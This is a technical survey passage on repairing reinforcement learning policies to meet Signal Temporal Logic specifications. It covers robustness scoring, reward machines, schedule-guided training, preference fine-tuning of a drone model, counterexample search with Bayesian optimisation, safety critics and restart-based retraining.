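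A common remedy replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation:

softmin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −(1/β) · ln(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)).

Every moment now contributes to the score, with the worst ones counting most, and β sets how strongly they dominate. Take the compliant lander run with margins of 3, 0.1 and 0.05, whose true robustness is 0.05. With β = 10 the formula gives about 0.003, which still has the right sign. With β = 1 it gives −0.64, so a compliant run looks like a clear violation. A small β spreads the credit widely but can give the score the wrong sign, while a large β again concentrates the credit on the worst moment. Singh and Saha went further and proposed a new way of scoring STL formulas, designed for generating rewards in real time.

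**Clauses in different units.** Suppose one clause of a specification is 4 metres short of compliance and another is 0.3 radians short. The score is the minimum of the two margins, −4, so improving the angle doesn't raise it until the distance is within 0.3 metres of its threshold. Dividing each margin by a typical value for that quantity makes the margins comparable without changing their signs.

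A weighted sum of the clause scores rewards progress on every clause, but it lets a surplus on one clause offset a violation of another. With both weights at 1, a run with 2 metres to spare and an angle 0.3 radians over the limit scores 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Raising the angle's weight to 10 lowers the score to −1, but with 4 metres to spare it rises to 1. No fixed weight prevents this if the surplus can keep growing. Capping each clause's score at zero prevents it because a satisfied clause then adds nothing to the sum, but the agent also gets no reward for a safety margin.

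**Implications that never trigger.** "If A then B" is true whenever A is false, so an agent can satisfy it by avoiding A. The lander's tilt rule applies only below a height of 5, so a lander that hovers at height 100 scores 95. One that comes down perfectly upright scores at most 0.5, because near the ground the score depends only on the angle. An agent that trains on this score alone should learn to stay in the air.

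Keeping the old reward helps here, since it still rewards landing. Another option is to add "eventually landed" to the specification. Either way, the satisfaction rate doesn't show whether the agent is avoiding the condition, since a hovering lander satisfies the rule on every run. An evaluator should also count the runs in which the condition occurred. *RLRom* (Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang) presents a tool suited to such checks. It connects STL to common reinforcement learning frameworks, and it can both train agents and monitor them for intended and unexpected behaviour. The tool is general-purpose and has no special procedure for starting from a partly compliant policy.

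### Reward machines: a compact memory

A reward machine keeps only the part of the history that the specification needs. For "visit A, then B", it records whether the agent has visited A. Timed requirements also need clocks. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates an STL formula into an automaton that runs alongside the agent. The automaton consists of locations joined by transitions, and a location is "accepting" if the requirement is on track there. The agent receives the automaton's locations and clocks as part of its input, and its reward depends on how much of the automaton is in accepting locations.

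Their worked example has a target region between 3 and 5. The agent must eventually reach it and, from then on, return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The machine distributes a total probability of 1 over its locations and pays 0.1 times the share in accepting ones. It also treats every position as slightly noisy. A position on the boundary counts as 50% inside, and one at least half a unit further in counts as 100% inside. After the agent has committed to staying in the region, the example runs as follows:

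| Position | Time since last observation | What the machine does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.6 | Counts 0.6 as inside. Of the other 0.4, half stays accepting to watch for later departures and half starts a timer. | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | Starts a second timer with 0.2. Half of the first timer's 0.2 counts as back in time. | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | Accepts the second timer's 0.2. The first timer has passed one unit, so its last 0.1 is lost for good. | 0.09 |

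The agent never left the region, but it stayed close to the edge, so it lost a tenth of all future reward. This penalty creates a safety margin without adding up distances, and the agent gains nothing by moving further in once it is comfortably inside. The penalty also reduces the worst-moment problem, because after one slip the agent still has nine tenths of the reward to protect. With a running minimum, its later behaviour wouldn't matter unless it got even worse.

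Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The proof covers only that maximum, and a learned policy's return is estimated from a finite number of runs. The machine's memory is also limited, to 50 entries in the experiments, and once it is full any new obligation counts as failed. This rule is cautious, but it could make a demanding specification impossible to learn.

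The experiments used five simulated systems, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand, and measured one position, x, in each. The simpler specification required the agent to reach x > 3 and then x < −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The full one also required it to return to the region between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of visiting either target. This added condition applies only after a visit, so an agent could satisfy it by never leaving the middle, but the agent must also visit both targets to meet the first requirement. The comparison agents trained on robustness computed by RTAMT at every step. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions as extra input, and others used a recurrent network, which learns what to remember.

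All agents trained with PPO for 400,000 steps, over five random seeds. On the simpler specification, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%, and the comparison agents matched them on only one of the five systems. On the full specification, the comparison agents did much worse, while the reward machines stayed at or near the optimum. A version without the noisy positions satisfied the specification about as often but usually with smaller margins, so the noise mainly improves robustness.

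An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so the agents with 500 past positions had the complete history. They still did poorly, so lack of information can't be the whole explanation. The robustness reward may have been misleading, or the long input may have been too hard to learn from. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the reward machine changes both the memory and the reward. It also doesn't test the problem of units, because every clause concerns the same position.

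All the agents trained from scratch, and Bozkurt and colleagues removed each environment's original reward so that their agents learned only from the specification. These experiments therefore don't show how an already trained policy responds when the machine's memory is added to its inputs, or how well it would still perform its original task after repair.

### TGPO: fixing the times first

Much of the difficulty in an "eventually" clause comes from not knowing when the agent should act. If a robot must reach A and B at some point within 160 steps, a reward designer doesn't know which to encourage first. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) assigns a time to each goal, then trains the agent on that schedule. With A scheduled for step 35 and B for step 120, the task becomes a sequence of ordinary goals, and the agent can earn reward for progress towards the current one.

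Their program breaks the formula into regions to reach, regions to stay in and regions to avoid. It adds to the agent's input the current time, the number of goals completed and a record of which "avoid" rules the agent has broken. The reward is a weighted sum of four terms: closeness to the current goal, completion of a goal, completion of all goals without breaking an "avoid" rule, and a penalty for breaking one. The program uses robustness only at the last step, so most of the signal is available throughout the run, but the designer has to choose the four weights.

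Some schedules are impossible, for example because B is too far from A to reach in the time allowed. The program searches for good schedules using the critic, which estimates the return that the policy would earn from the starting state under a given schedule. A random search called Metropolis–Hastings changes the schedule a little at a time. It always accepts a new schedule with a higher estimate, and sometimes accepts one with a lower estimate so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre schedule. In the basic version, it has a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of accepting a schedule whose estimate is lower by 1. Because an untrained critic is unreliable, the program also draws some schedules uniformly at random and reuses those that produced the highest robustness. After training, the program samples several schedules and has the policy follow the one with the highest estimate.

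Meng and colleagues report an average improvement of 31.6% in task success over the best competing method across five simulated environments, the largest with 29 dimensions. Their method doesn't cover formulas with "or", which include implications, or formulas that require something to happen repeatedly, though they describe how additional variables could represent both. The method avoids the never-triggering problem because it excludes the formulas that cause it, such as the lander's tilt rule.

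Again, the policy is trained from scratch, with the schedule as one of its inputs. An existing policy might make the search for a schedule easier, because its compliant runs contain arrival times known to be feasible. Schedules built from those times would also keep the repaired policy's behavior close to the original's. Meng and colleagues did not set out to test this extension.

### Preferences between runs

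Training the agent on preferences instead of a reward for each run removes several of the problems above. A preference records only which of two runs was better. If one run satisfies the specification and the other violates it, the first ranks higher whatever units the clauses use. The agent also gains nothing from pushing a margin far beyond what the specification requires.

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an already trained policy. It starts from π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The robot is a simulated quadcopter in ten warehouse environments, with six written tasks that require it to reach target regions in order. After training on 3,000 recorded flights without any formal requirements, the base model completes about nine in ten tasks. It receives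 no STL formula, so it satisfies one only when its usual route happens to comply, on 41% to 57% of runs depending on the test set. The goal is to make it follow a formula supplied at run time while still carrying out the written task.

Because one flight can satisfy many formulas and violate many others, Wang and colleagues could draw their training data from recorded flights instead of collecting new ones for each formula. They generated formulas from 90 templates, with conditions on the drone's position such as "eventually stay above a certain height", and used a monitor to score the flights against them. This yielded 8,886 satisfying examples for 1,224 formulas. For 6,754 of these examples, the data also contained a violating flight with the same task, the same environment and a similar starting point, which gave 13,494 pairs.

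The model can't take a formula as input directly, so a second network converts the formula into additional inputs. This network represents the formula as a graph that links each operator to its operands. It is trained to predict the robustness of recorded flights before it is connected to the main model, which then trains in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learns to imitate the flights that satisfy the formula, which is one of its inputs. It generates each action by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves step by step towards a plausible action. The training loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts those movements for a recorded action. A low loss roughly means that the model is likely to produce that action.

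The second stage uses the pairs. A frozen copy of the first-stage model serves as the reference. For each flight, the score q is the reference model's loss minus the current model's loss, so q is positive if the current model has become more likely to fly that way. With + for the satisfying flight and − for the violating one, the training loss is

H(β(q⁺ − q⁻) − c) + λ · max(0, ℓ⁺(current) − ℓ⁺(reference)).

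H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. The first term pushes the preference for the satisfying flight towards a fixed target c but not past it. All losses are averages over several time windows of a flight, because the formula applies to the whole flight.

The second term, the anchor, penalizes the model when it gets worse at imitating the satisfying flight, which can happen even as its preference for that flight grows. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 1.0 on both flights, and training raises the loss to 1.2 on the satisfying flight and to 1.5 on the violating one. Then q⁺ = −0.2 and q⁻ = −0.5, so the preference has grown by 0.3, and the anchor adds a penalty of 0.2λ. The anchor is zero when the model imitates the satisfying flight at least as well as the reference model does.

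This second stage is preference optimisation on stored runs. The drone does not fly during training and receives no reward, so the method avoids the risk and cost of exploration. However, the model also gets no data on the consequences of its own changes. Wang and colleagues evaluate both sets of actions with the camera images from the satisfying flight, so at this stage the model learns which actions to avoid on a compliant route, but not how to recover after straying onto a violating one.

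They tested the result on formulas from training, on familiar templates with new numbers, and on new templates. The table gives the satisfaction rate, then the success rate on the written task, both in percent.

| Method | Formulas from training | New numbers | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
| First stage only | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
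| Imitation plus robustness | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| Imitation plus robustness, double weight | 78.8 / 45.0 | 72.1 / 47.4 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Both stages | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

The full method raised the satisfaction rate by 25 to 41 percentage points and lowered task success by less than two points. The two middle rows are for models trained to maximise a smooth version of robustness directly, which works poorly because the margin has no upper limit. On the formulas from training, the double-weight version reached a mean robustness of 2.33, against 0.81 for the full method, but the extra robustness came from overshooting on runs that already complied. It satisfied the formula slightly less often than the full method and completed only half as many tasks, and its lowest robustness on any run was −5.79, compared with −1.62.

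The preference method satisfies the specification only slightly more often than direct robustness training. On new templates, the rates are 82.0% and 81.8%, a difference of about one run in 560. Its 3.2-point lead on formulas from training, with 600 runs per method, could also be due to chance. The clear difference is that a drone trained with the preference method still performs its task.

Part of the gain comes from the network that processes the formulas. Without its preliminary training on robustness, the first stage reached only 46.7% on the training formulas, barely above the base model, compared with 61.7% with that training. When the researchers added the formula to the written instruction as text instead of using the network, the model reached 66.5% after both stages, compared with 82.0%. They did not test the second stage without the anchor, so it is unclear how much the anchor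 helped preserve task success.

These numbers may not hold for real drones, because the simulator moved the drone to the positions the model predicted, which removes much of the difficulty of flying. About a fifth of the runs still violated their formula, and the published rates do not count regressions.

Other methods leave a generative policy's weights unchanged and use robustness at run time to shape the distribution from which the policy samples its actions. Wang and colleagues note that this requires additional computation while the robot is operating, whereas the changed behaviour of their own model is stored in its weights.

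Learning from pairs works here because the base model complies with the specification only some of the time. If no recorded run satisfies a formula, there is no run to imitate or to prefer over a violating one. A policy that almost never violates its specification produces too few violating runs to form pairs.

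## Finding counterexamples and correcting the policy near them

Ordinary training usually misses rare violations, so a counterexample-guided loop searches for conditions under which the policy fails. It then corrects the policy on those cases and searches again, because a correction may be incomplete or cause new failures. The loop ends when a search finds no failures or the budget runs out. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta developed such a loop for policies that had already converged to a high reward.

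### Searching for a violation

The search varies a few numbers within fixed bounds, such as the lander's initial position and velocity. For each setting, it simulates a run and computes a score that is negative if the run violates the specification, so it looks for violations by minimising the score. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta get the score by negating the specification. For the lander's tilt rule, the search therefore looks for a run in which height − 5 and angle + 0.5 are both below zero at the same moment.

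Simulations are slow, and no formula links the settings to the score. Bayesian optimisation therefore fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next setting. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the score at every untried setting. It assumes that similar settings produce similar scores. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta set the correlation between two settings at distance d to e^(−d²), which is 0.99 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2.

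The search then picks the setting with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its score would fall below the lowest score so far, counting a higher score as zero improvement. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.2. One candidate has a predicted score of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their expected improvements are 0.008 and 0.06, so the search tries the second candidate. Its predicted score is higher, but the prediction is uncertain enough that the actual score could be far below 0.2.

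A specification with several conditions needs a separate Gaussian process for each condition, as Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues explain in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018). The rules for "and" and "or" take the minimum or maximum of the conditions' scores, which creates sharp corners even when each score varies smoothly. For example, the larger of x and −x has a corner at zero. A Gaussian process with the usual settings assumes a smooth function, so a single model of the combined score can mislead the search.

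Ghosh and colleagues model each condition separately, take a pessimistic prediction from each (the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation), and then combine these predictions using the minimum and maximum. If the combined pessimistic score is positive for every setting, the controller satisfies the specification with high probability, provided the conditions meet the models' smoothness assumptions. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta adopt the separate models but stop after 200 runs, so failing to find a counterexample does not give them the same assurance.

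Repair needs many different failures, but an ordinary optimiser looks for a single minimum. *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) describes removing the area around each failure from the search. The method starts at the failure and moves along each parameter in both directions until the score returns to zero. These points define a box, and the search continues outside it. A box fits a slanted failure region poorly, so it can leave out part of that region or enclose part of a different one.

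They remove boxes only when the environment's random seed is fixed, because with a changing seed the same setting can fail for a different reason. Without removal, the search may find the same fault many times, so forty failing runs could come from only a few faults.

### Correcting the policy near the failure

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use a toy grid to show how they correct a policy using a failure. The agent starts at (0,0) or (1,0), with the row given first, and has to reach (0,3) by moving left or up. From (0,0) it goes left three times and stays safe. From (1,0) the reward-maximising policy goes left three times and then up, which takes it through the forbidden cell (1,1).

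The method first finds the earliest state on the run that violates the specification, which is (1,1) in the grid. The mistake came one step earlier, at (1,0), so correction has to begin before the violation. The method then trains a second network, the sub-policy, from random weights on runs that start in the states before the violation. The sub-policy's return is the task reward plus 10 times the violation score, so a violation of −0.3 lowers the return by 3 points, which is very little compared with a lander's 200 or more. The paper gives no rule for choosing this multiplier. In the grid, the sub-policy should learn to go up from (1,0) to (0,0) and then follow the safe route. This also takes four moves.

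The next step transfers the correction to the old policy with a modified PPO update. Ordinary PPO compares an action's new probability with its probability before the batch. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compare it with the probability under the sub-policy:

w = π(a | s) / π_sub(a | s),

where π is the policy under repair. They use only actions from sub-policy runs that satisfy the specification throughout, and they set the advantage of each action to 1. With a clipping range of 0.2, PPO's objective then reduces to min(w, 1.2). The update makes each of these actions more probable until the policy is 1.2 times as likely to choose it as the sub-policy is.

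Suppose that at (1,0) the old policy goes up with probability 0.05 and the sub-policy with probability 0.9. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.056, so the update raises the probability of "up" and lowers that of "left". The increase would stop at 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the probability of "up" keeps moving towards 1 as long as the updates continue. If the sub-policy went up with probability 0.6, the increase would stop at 0.72.

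The clipping therefore no longer keeps the new policy close to the old one. In ordinary PPO, the incentive to make an action more likely ends after a 20% increase in its probability, but here nothing in the objective stops the probability of "up" from growing twentyfold. The old behaviour is protected only because the updates are few and use only states from failing runs. These updates can still change the policy in other states, because the policy uses the same weights for all states and no term in the objective prevents such changes.

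The update is also weakest where the old policy is furthest from the correction. If the network uses a softmax to turn action scores into probabilities, the gradient on the score for "up" has size p(1 − p)/0.9, where p is the current probability of "up". This is 0.28 at p = 0.5, 0.05 at p = 0.05 and 0.001 at p = 0.001. The method uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales small gradients overall, but a correction the old policy almost never tries still has little effect compared with the others in the same batch.

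Setting the advantage to 1 avoids relying on the old critic, which predicts the old reward and may assign a safe detour a lower value than the violating route. But it also treats all compliant actions as equally good, whether they lead to a quick landing or a slow one.

For the grid, the supplement lists the network's weights before and after the update. In the first layer, the weights on one input changed by up to 0.06 and those on the other by less than 0.0003. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta take the small changes as evidence that the update keeps the good behaviour. But the grid is an easy example. If the inputs are the row and column numbers, the weights that changed most multiply the row number, which is 1 at the faulty cell and 0 all along the safe route, so the first layer's correction has almost no effect on that route. A lander's good and bad runs are harder to separate.

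### Failures and policy distance in four environments

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta tested policies for balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, walking on two legs (BipedalWalker) and landing. The table gives the average number of failures in 200 runs for random search, grid search and Bayesian optimisation, and then the distance between the original and refined policies.

| Environment | Random | Grid | Bayesian | Policy distance |
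|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 123.7 | 159 | 174.4 | 1.3 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 11 | 80.1 | 10.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 35.6 | 39 | 40.6 | 11.2 |
| Lunar lander | 1.7 | 3 | 40.9 | 2.2 |

Random search samples without targeting failures, so its counts give a rough estimate of the true failure rate within the chosen bounds. That rate is about 1% for the pendulum and the lander, 18% for the walker and 62% for the cart-pole. Bayesian optimisation found 40 times as many failures as random search for the pendulum and 24 times as many for the lander, but only 14% more for the walker, which suggests that its model is worth using when failures are rare.

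The cart-pole policy fails so often that its specification is worth checking. As printed, one clause requires the pole's angle to be greater than 0.2, which a well-balanced pole would violate. The 0.2 was presumably meant as an upper limit.

To measure policy distance, they ran both policies 1,000 times, added the failing runs and their corrected versions, and compared the states along each pair of runs. The distance for a pair is the square root of the sum of squared differences, and the table gives the average. This distance grows with the length of the run and the number of state variables, and it depends on their units, so the walker's 11.2 and the lander's 2.2 are not comparable. There is also no figure for ordinary retraining to compare them with. For the pendulum, a plot of actions shows that the refined policy uses extreme actions less often but otherwise pushes in the same directions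 as before. The tables don't give the refined policies' returns, so it is unclear how much reward the correction sacrifices.

The supplement adds three simulated walking and running robots, with 17 to 36 failures and distances between 5.4 and 5.9. All three requirements set minimum performance levels, such as staying upright for more than 500 steps, so these experiments don't test a conflict between reward and specification.

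### Refinement against training from scratch

The main comparison has four policies. Policy A was trained from scratch with a penalty for violations. Policy B is the sub-policy, trained from scratch on the counterexamples alone. Policy C was trained from scratch on both the original training conditions and the counterexamples, with the penalty. Policy D is the refined policy. Each entry gives the number of failures in a new search of 200 runs, then the number of training steps.

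| Environment | A: penalty | B: counterexamples only | C: both | D: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 179; 900K | 52; 150K | 0; 1M | 0; 150K + 80K |
| Pendulum | 89; 1.6M | 102; 850K | 0; 1.8M | 89; 850K + 20K |
| BipedalWalker | 45; 7.5M | 145; 2.8M | 41; 8M | 0; 2.8M + 20K |
| Lunar lander | 42; 1.1M | 18; 400K | 5; 1.2M | 0; 400K + 20K |

The walker provides the strongest evidence for refinement. Its original policy failed about 41 times and the sub-policy 145 times, but after 20,000 steps of transfer between them, the search found no failures. The sub-policy had learned the corrections but not how to walk in general, which the original policy could already do. Training from scratch with the same counterexamples took 8 million steps and still left 41 failures.

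The step counts understate how many steps refinement takes. In every row, the first figure for D equals the figure for B, so it appears to include the sub-policy's training but not the original policy's. Omitting the original training is fair if the owner already has that policy, but the figure also omits the search, and 200 runs of more than 100 steps each would take more steps than the 20,000-step update.

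The table's pendulum row lists 89 failures for the refined policy, but Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that the refined policies showed no counterexamples after 200 search runs. Policy A's entry is also 89, so the refined policy's figure may be a copying error. If it is right, refinement did not reduce failures on the pendulum, while training from scratch with counterexamples eliminated them.

"No failures" also means only that one search found none. Bayesian optimisation beat random search on the original policies, but nobody measured how well it finds the rarer failures that remain after a repair. The table gives single counts without spread, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

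The comparison omits an obvious baseline, which is to continue training the old policy on the counterexamples with the penalty, without a sub-policy or a modified ratio. All three baselines it does include start from random weights, so the results support starting from a trained policy but can't show whether this update is a good way to retrain that policy.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee, needs smooth conditions and can't handle temporal specifications. The last restriction is fundamental, because a run that never visits the break room violates "eventually visit the break room" but contains no first violating state from which to work backwards.

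### When there is no safe route to the goal

The sub-policy is trained to complete the task safely, which is sometimes impossible. In *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) address this case and extend the method to teams of agents. They first apply the sub-policy method to every failure, as though a safe detour existed. If a run still fails, they continue training the updated policy from just before the violation, this time for safety alone. In their grid example, an agent that can't get past a burning cell learns to wait in front of it.

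The example also shows why the old critic evaluates such corrections poorly. Walking through the fire and on to the goal earns a total of 7. Waiting for six steps earns −2 per step, a total of −12 (the paper prints −10). Based on reward, waiting has a negative advantage, so PPO would make it less likely. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore calculate the advantage with a critic that has learned the safety signal. For failures with a detour, they replace the constant 1 with the advantage from the sub-policy's own critic and update only when that advantage is positive.

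Correcting one violation can also cause another. In the same grid, an agent can avoid the fire by going up, but then it collides with its teammate. Once the penalty covers every violated rule, the better choice is to wait one step and then go up. The later paper also derives a minimum weight for the penalty, which the earlier method lacked, so that the penalty outweighs the reward at each violating step.

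The tests used two walkers carrying a package, three cars driving in a platoon, and a robotic ant whose legs act as separate agents. For the walkers, failures fell from 156 to 8 after the first stage and to 0 after the second. For the cars, they fell from 96 to 5 and then to 0, and for the ant, from 185 to 32 and then to 10. The ant's last ten failures start in states from which it can't recover, so no retraining would remove them. A new search of 200 runs on the refined walkers found no violations, which is some evidence that the refinement didn't introduce new ones.

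Gangopadhyay and colleagues also reran the 2021 update, with the advantage set to 1 and the specifications handled one at a time. It corrected fewer failures than the new method in all three systems. But the new method also adds the second training stage and penalises all violations together, so the difference can't be attributed to the advantage alone.

### Searching for violations of timed rules

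The search can handle temporal specifications, even though the 2021 correction step can't. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, used it to train a simulated ship to obey traffic rules written in STL. When the ship has to give way to another vessel on a collision course, it must change course visibly by one deadline and remove the collision risk by a second. The policy learns from scratch, with the search running throughout training, so this isn't refinement, but the search design and the side effects still matter for repair.

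A plain robustness score is awkward here because a run in which the ships never meet satisfies the rule. Müller and colleagues therefore score the "if" part and the "then" part separately. The search first steers the other vessel into an encounter that triggers the rule, then looks for a bad response from the trained ship. The other vessel must obey its own traffic rules, so that any violation is the trained ship's fault. The researchers also convert distances, angles and speeds into approximate times to make the margins comparable, for example by dividing a distance by the maximum speed.

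Overall compliance on 10,000 random scenarios barely changed, from 95.7% for ordinary PPO to between 96.3% and 96.6% with three search algorithms, but the rule never applied in most of these scenarios. Where it did apply, compliance rose from 78.3% to about 90%. On scenarios from the search, it rose from 35.9% to between 71.7% and 73.3%.

However, the ship reached its goal less often on the random scenarios, in about 45% of runs, down from 75.1%. Müller and colleagues had tuned the learning settings for ordinary PPO and kept them for the other agents, which may explain part of the drop. Those agents also trained only on scenarios that the search had produced, so they saw few easy voyages. Mixing counterexamples with ordinary starting conditions would be a sensible precaution when repairing a policy.

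### A critic that predicts violations

In all these methods, simulation is the only way to learn whether a changed policy still fails. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose to train a network that predicts the answer. They assume that each action has a fixed outcome and that a function c(s) is at least zero exactly when state s is safe. The value to predict is the worst score on the run that follows from a state:

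V(s₀) = the minimum of c(s₀), c(s₁), …, c(s_T).

This is the robustness of "always safe". The network that estimates it is a safety critic, written V̂ here. The repair then becomes a constrained problem:

maximise the expected return over all starting states,
subject to V̂(s₀) ≥ 0 for every counterexample s₀ found so far.

In principle, an optimiser could include the simulated run itself in the constraint. It would then need a new simulation for every candidate policy. The gradient would also have to pass through every step of the run, being multiplied by a factor at each one. If that factor were 1.1 at each of 200 steps, the gradient would grow by a factor of about 190 million.

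Errors in the critic can hide faults in the policy. Suppose the critic predicts +0.1 for a starting state from which the lander actually scores −0.3. The constraint then appears to hold, so the optimisation does not correct the policy. Boetius and Leue therefore repair the critic first, by training it under the constraint that V̂(s₀) < 0 for every counterexample that still fails. They then update the policy with the corrected critic, simulate the counterexamples again, and repeat the process until none of them fails. The method needs simulation for these checks and for finding new counterexamples, but not for every optimisation step.

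Repair could alternate indefinitely between two unsafe policies. After the first policy update, the critic retrains on the new policy's failures and may no longer rate the original behaviour as unsafe. The next update could then restore the original policy. To prevent this, Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

The paper defines the critic as a function of the state alone, but a prediction that doesn't depend on the policy's action can't be used to work out how the policy should change. The critic would need the action as an input too. It could then keep rating the old action in a state as unsafe while rating the new one as safe. The paper has no experiments, so it is unknown whether joint repair works or how many simulations it saves.

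### Whether the loop ends

A loop that always finds one more counterexample never delivers a policy. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when this can happen. In their version, each round looks for the worst violation, adds it to a list, and finds the best model that handles every case on the list. They prove that if the loop ends, its result is an optimal solution of the full repair problem, which covers infinitely many inputs. Whether it ends depends on the model and the search:

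| Setting | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, linear specification, bounded inputs | Yes |
| Single neuron, linear specification, each input within fixed bounds | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | No |
| Any model, if the search may return any counterexample | No |

For linear models, the worst violation lies at a corner of the set of inputs. The set has finitely many corners, so the list of counterexamples can't grow forever. This argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because their worst violation can lie anywhere inside the set and can move after each repair.

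In their example for the last row, a model outputs θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative and θ should be as small as possible, so the right answer is θ = 1. If the search returns the worst violation, x = 1, the first repair sets θ to 1 and the loop ends. But the search could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each is a counterexample, and each repair raises θ just enough to fix it. After any number of rounds, θ is still below 1/2, and the model fails for every input above 1/2.

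The danger seems smaller in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired image classifiers, aircraft-control networks and other models, and searches that stopped at the first counterexample still led to successful repairs. On the larger networks, these searches usually needed more rounds but less total time, because finding the worst violation takes a long time. On the image classifier, a fast falsifier found counterexamples about ten times as quickly as the verifier did. The verifier ran once the falsifier found nothing more, and it often found further counterexamples before it could prove the network correct.

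These results concern networks that map one input to one output. In a reinforcement learning run, the policy network acts hundreds of times and each action changes the next input, so the guarantees may not cover even a linear policy. The proofs also assume that each round fixes every counterexample on the list, but a few gradient updates may not fix them all. Some loops don't keep a complete list either. For example, Müller and colleagues' training pool has a fixed size and discards its oldest scenarios, so an old failure can return unnoticed. An engineer who repairs a policy this way should keep every counterexample, rerun all of them after each update, and limit the number of rounds.

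## Restarting training where the policy fails

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta corrected failures by training a second network on them and modifying PPO's update. A simpler approach is to keep the learning algorithm unchanged and change the states where training episodes start. If some episodes start just before a known failure, the agent practises the difficult moment more often.

Suppose a lander fails once in 10,000 ordinary episodes. Over 100,000 episodes it fails about 10 times, and only one in 500 batches of twenty episodes includes a failure. Suppose instead that a tenth of the episodes start close to the failure, and half of those fail at first. At that rate, 100,000 episodes contain about 5,000 failures, and 64% of batches include at least one. The other half of the restarts succeed, so the agent can also compare the actions that led to failure with those that avoided it.

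Researchers first used restarts to raise returns. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) traces the idea to Kakade and Langford, who showed in 2002 that starting from a more even spread of states can, under certain conditions, improve performance from the original starting states. Later methods started episodes from states in expert demonstrations, or started them near the goal and gradually moved the start further away. To repair a policy, an engineer starts training episodes near states where the policy violated the specification.

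### ε-retrain: boxes around past violations

In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025) build the starting states from violations during training. The environment has to signal each violation, for example when a robot hits an obstacle. The method takes the state one step before the violation and turns every number in it into an interval of width ω. If a distance sensor read 0.055 just before the collision and ω is 0.05, its interval runs from 0.03 to 0.08. Together the intervals form a box, which Marzari and colleagues call a retrain area.

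A robot that keeps hitting the same corner would soon fill the memory with nearly identical boxes, so the method merges similar ones. It merges two boxes if, for every feature, their lower ends differ by at most β and their upper ends do too. The result is the smallest box that contains both. With β = 0.03, the interval from 0.03 to 0.08 merges with one from 0.05 to 0.10, since both ends differ by 0.02, and the result runs from 0.03 to 0.10. An interval from 0.08 to 0.13 stays separate from this result because their lower ends differ by 0.05. Since each new box has width ω, repeated merging can't stretch any side beyond ω + β.

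Merging also balances how often the agent practices at each corner. If 900 collisions happen at one corner and 10 at another, a random draw from the raw list picks the first corner about 99% of the time. Once each corner has a single box, the draw picks both equally often.

At the start of each episode, the agent begins in a random retrain area with probability ε and in an ordinary starting state otherwise. ε starts at 1 and falls linearly to a minimum. Marzari and colleagues introduce this decay to keep the agent from getting stuck with a poor mix of starting states, and they argue that it preserves the long-run convergence of the underlying algorithm. However, in the settings listed in the appendix of their 2024 preprint, *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, ε falls to 0.5 over the first three quarters of training and stays there. About half of the episodes still began in retrain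 areas at the end of training, so the convergence argument doesn't cover the version they tested.

### What the improvement guarantee covers

The paper's theoretical result extends one for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. An algorithm of this kind has to estimate how well a new policy will do from states that the old policy visited. The estimate gets worse as the policies diverge. If they choose different actions in any state with probability at most α, and no action's advantage is larger than k in size, the error is at most

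4α²γk / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and k = 1, this comes to about 4 points, four times the largest advantage. The algorithm guarantees an improvement only when the estimated gain exceeds such a bound.

With mixed starts, Marzari and colleagues replace k by (1 − ε)k + εk′, where k′ is the largest advantage on runs from the retrain areas. They assume that ordinary episodes start uniformly across the whole state space, which includes the retrain areas, so k′ can't exceed k and the bound is never worse than before. If k′ were half of k and ε were 0.5, the error in the example would fall from 4 points to 3.

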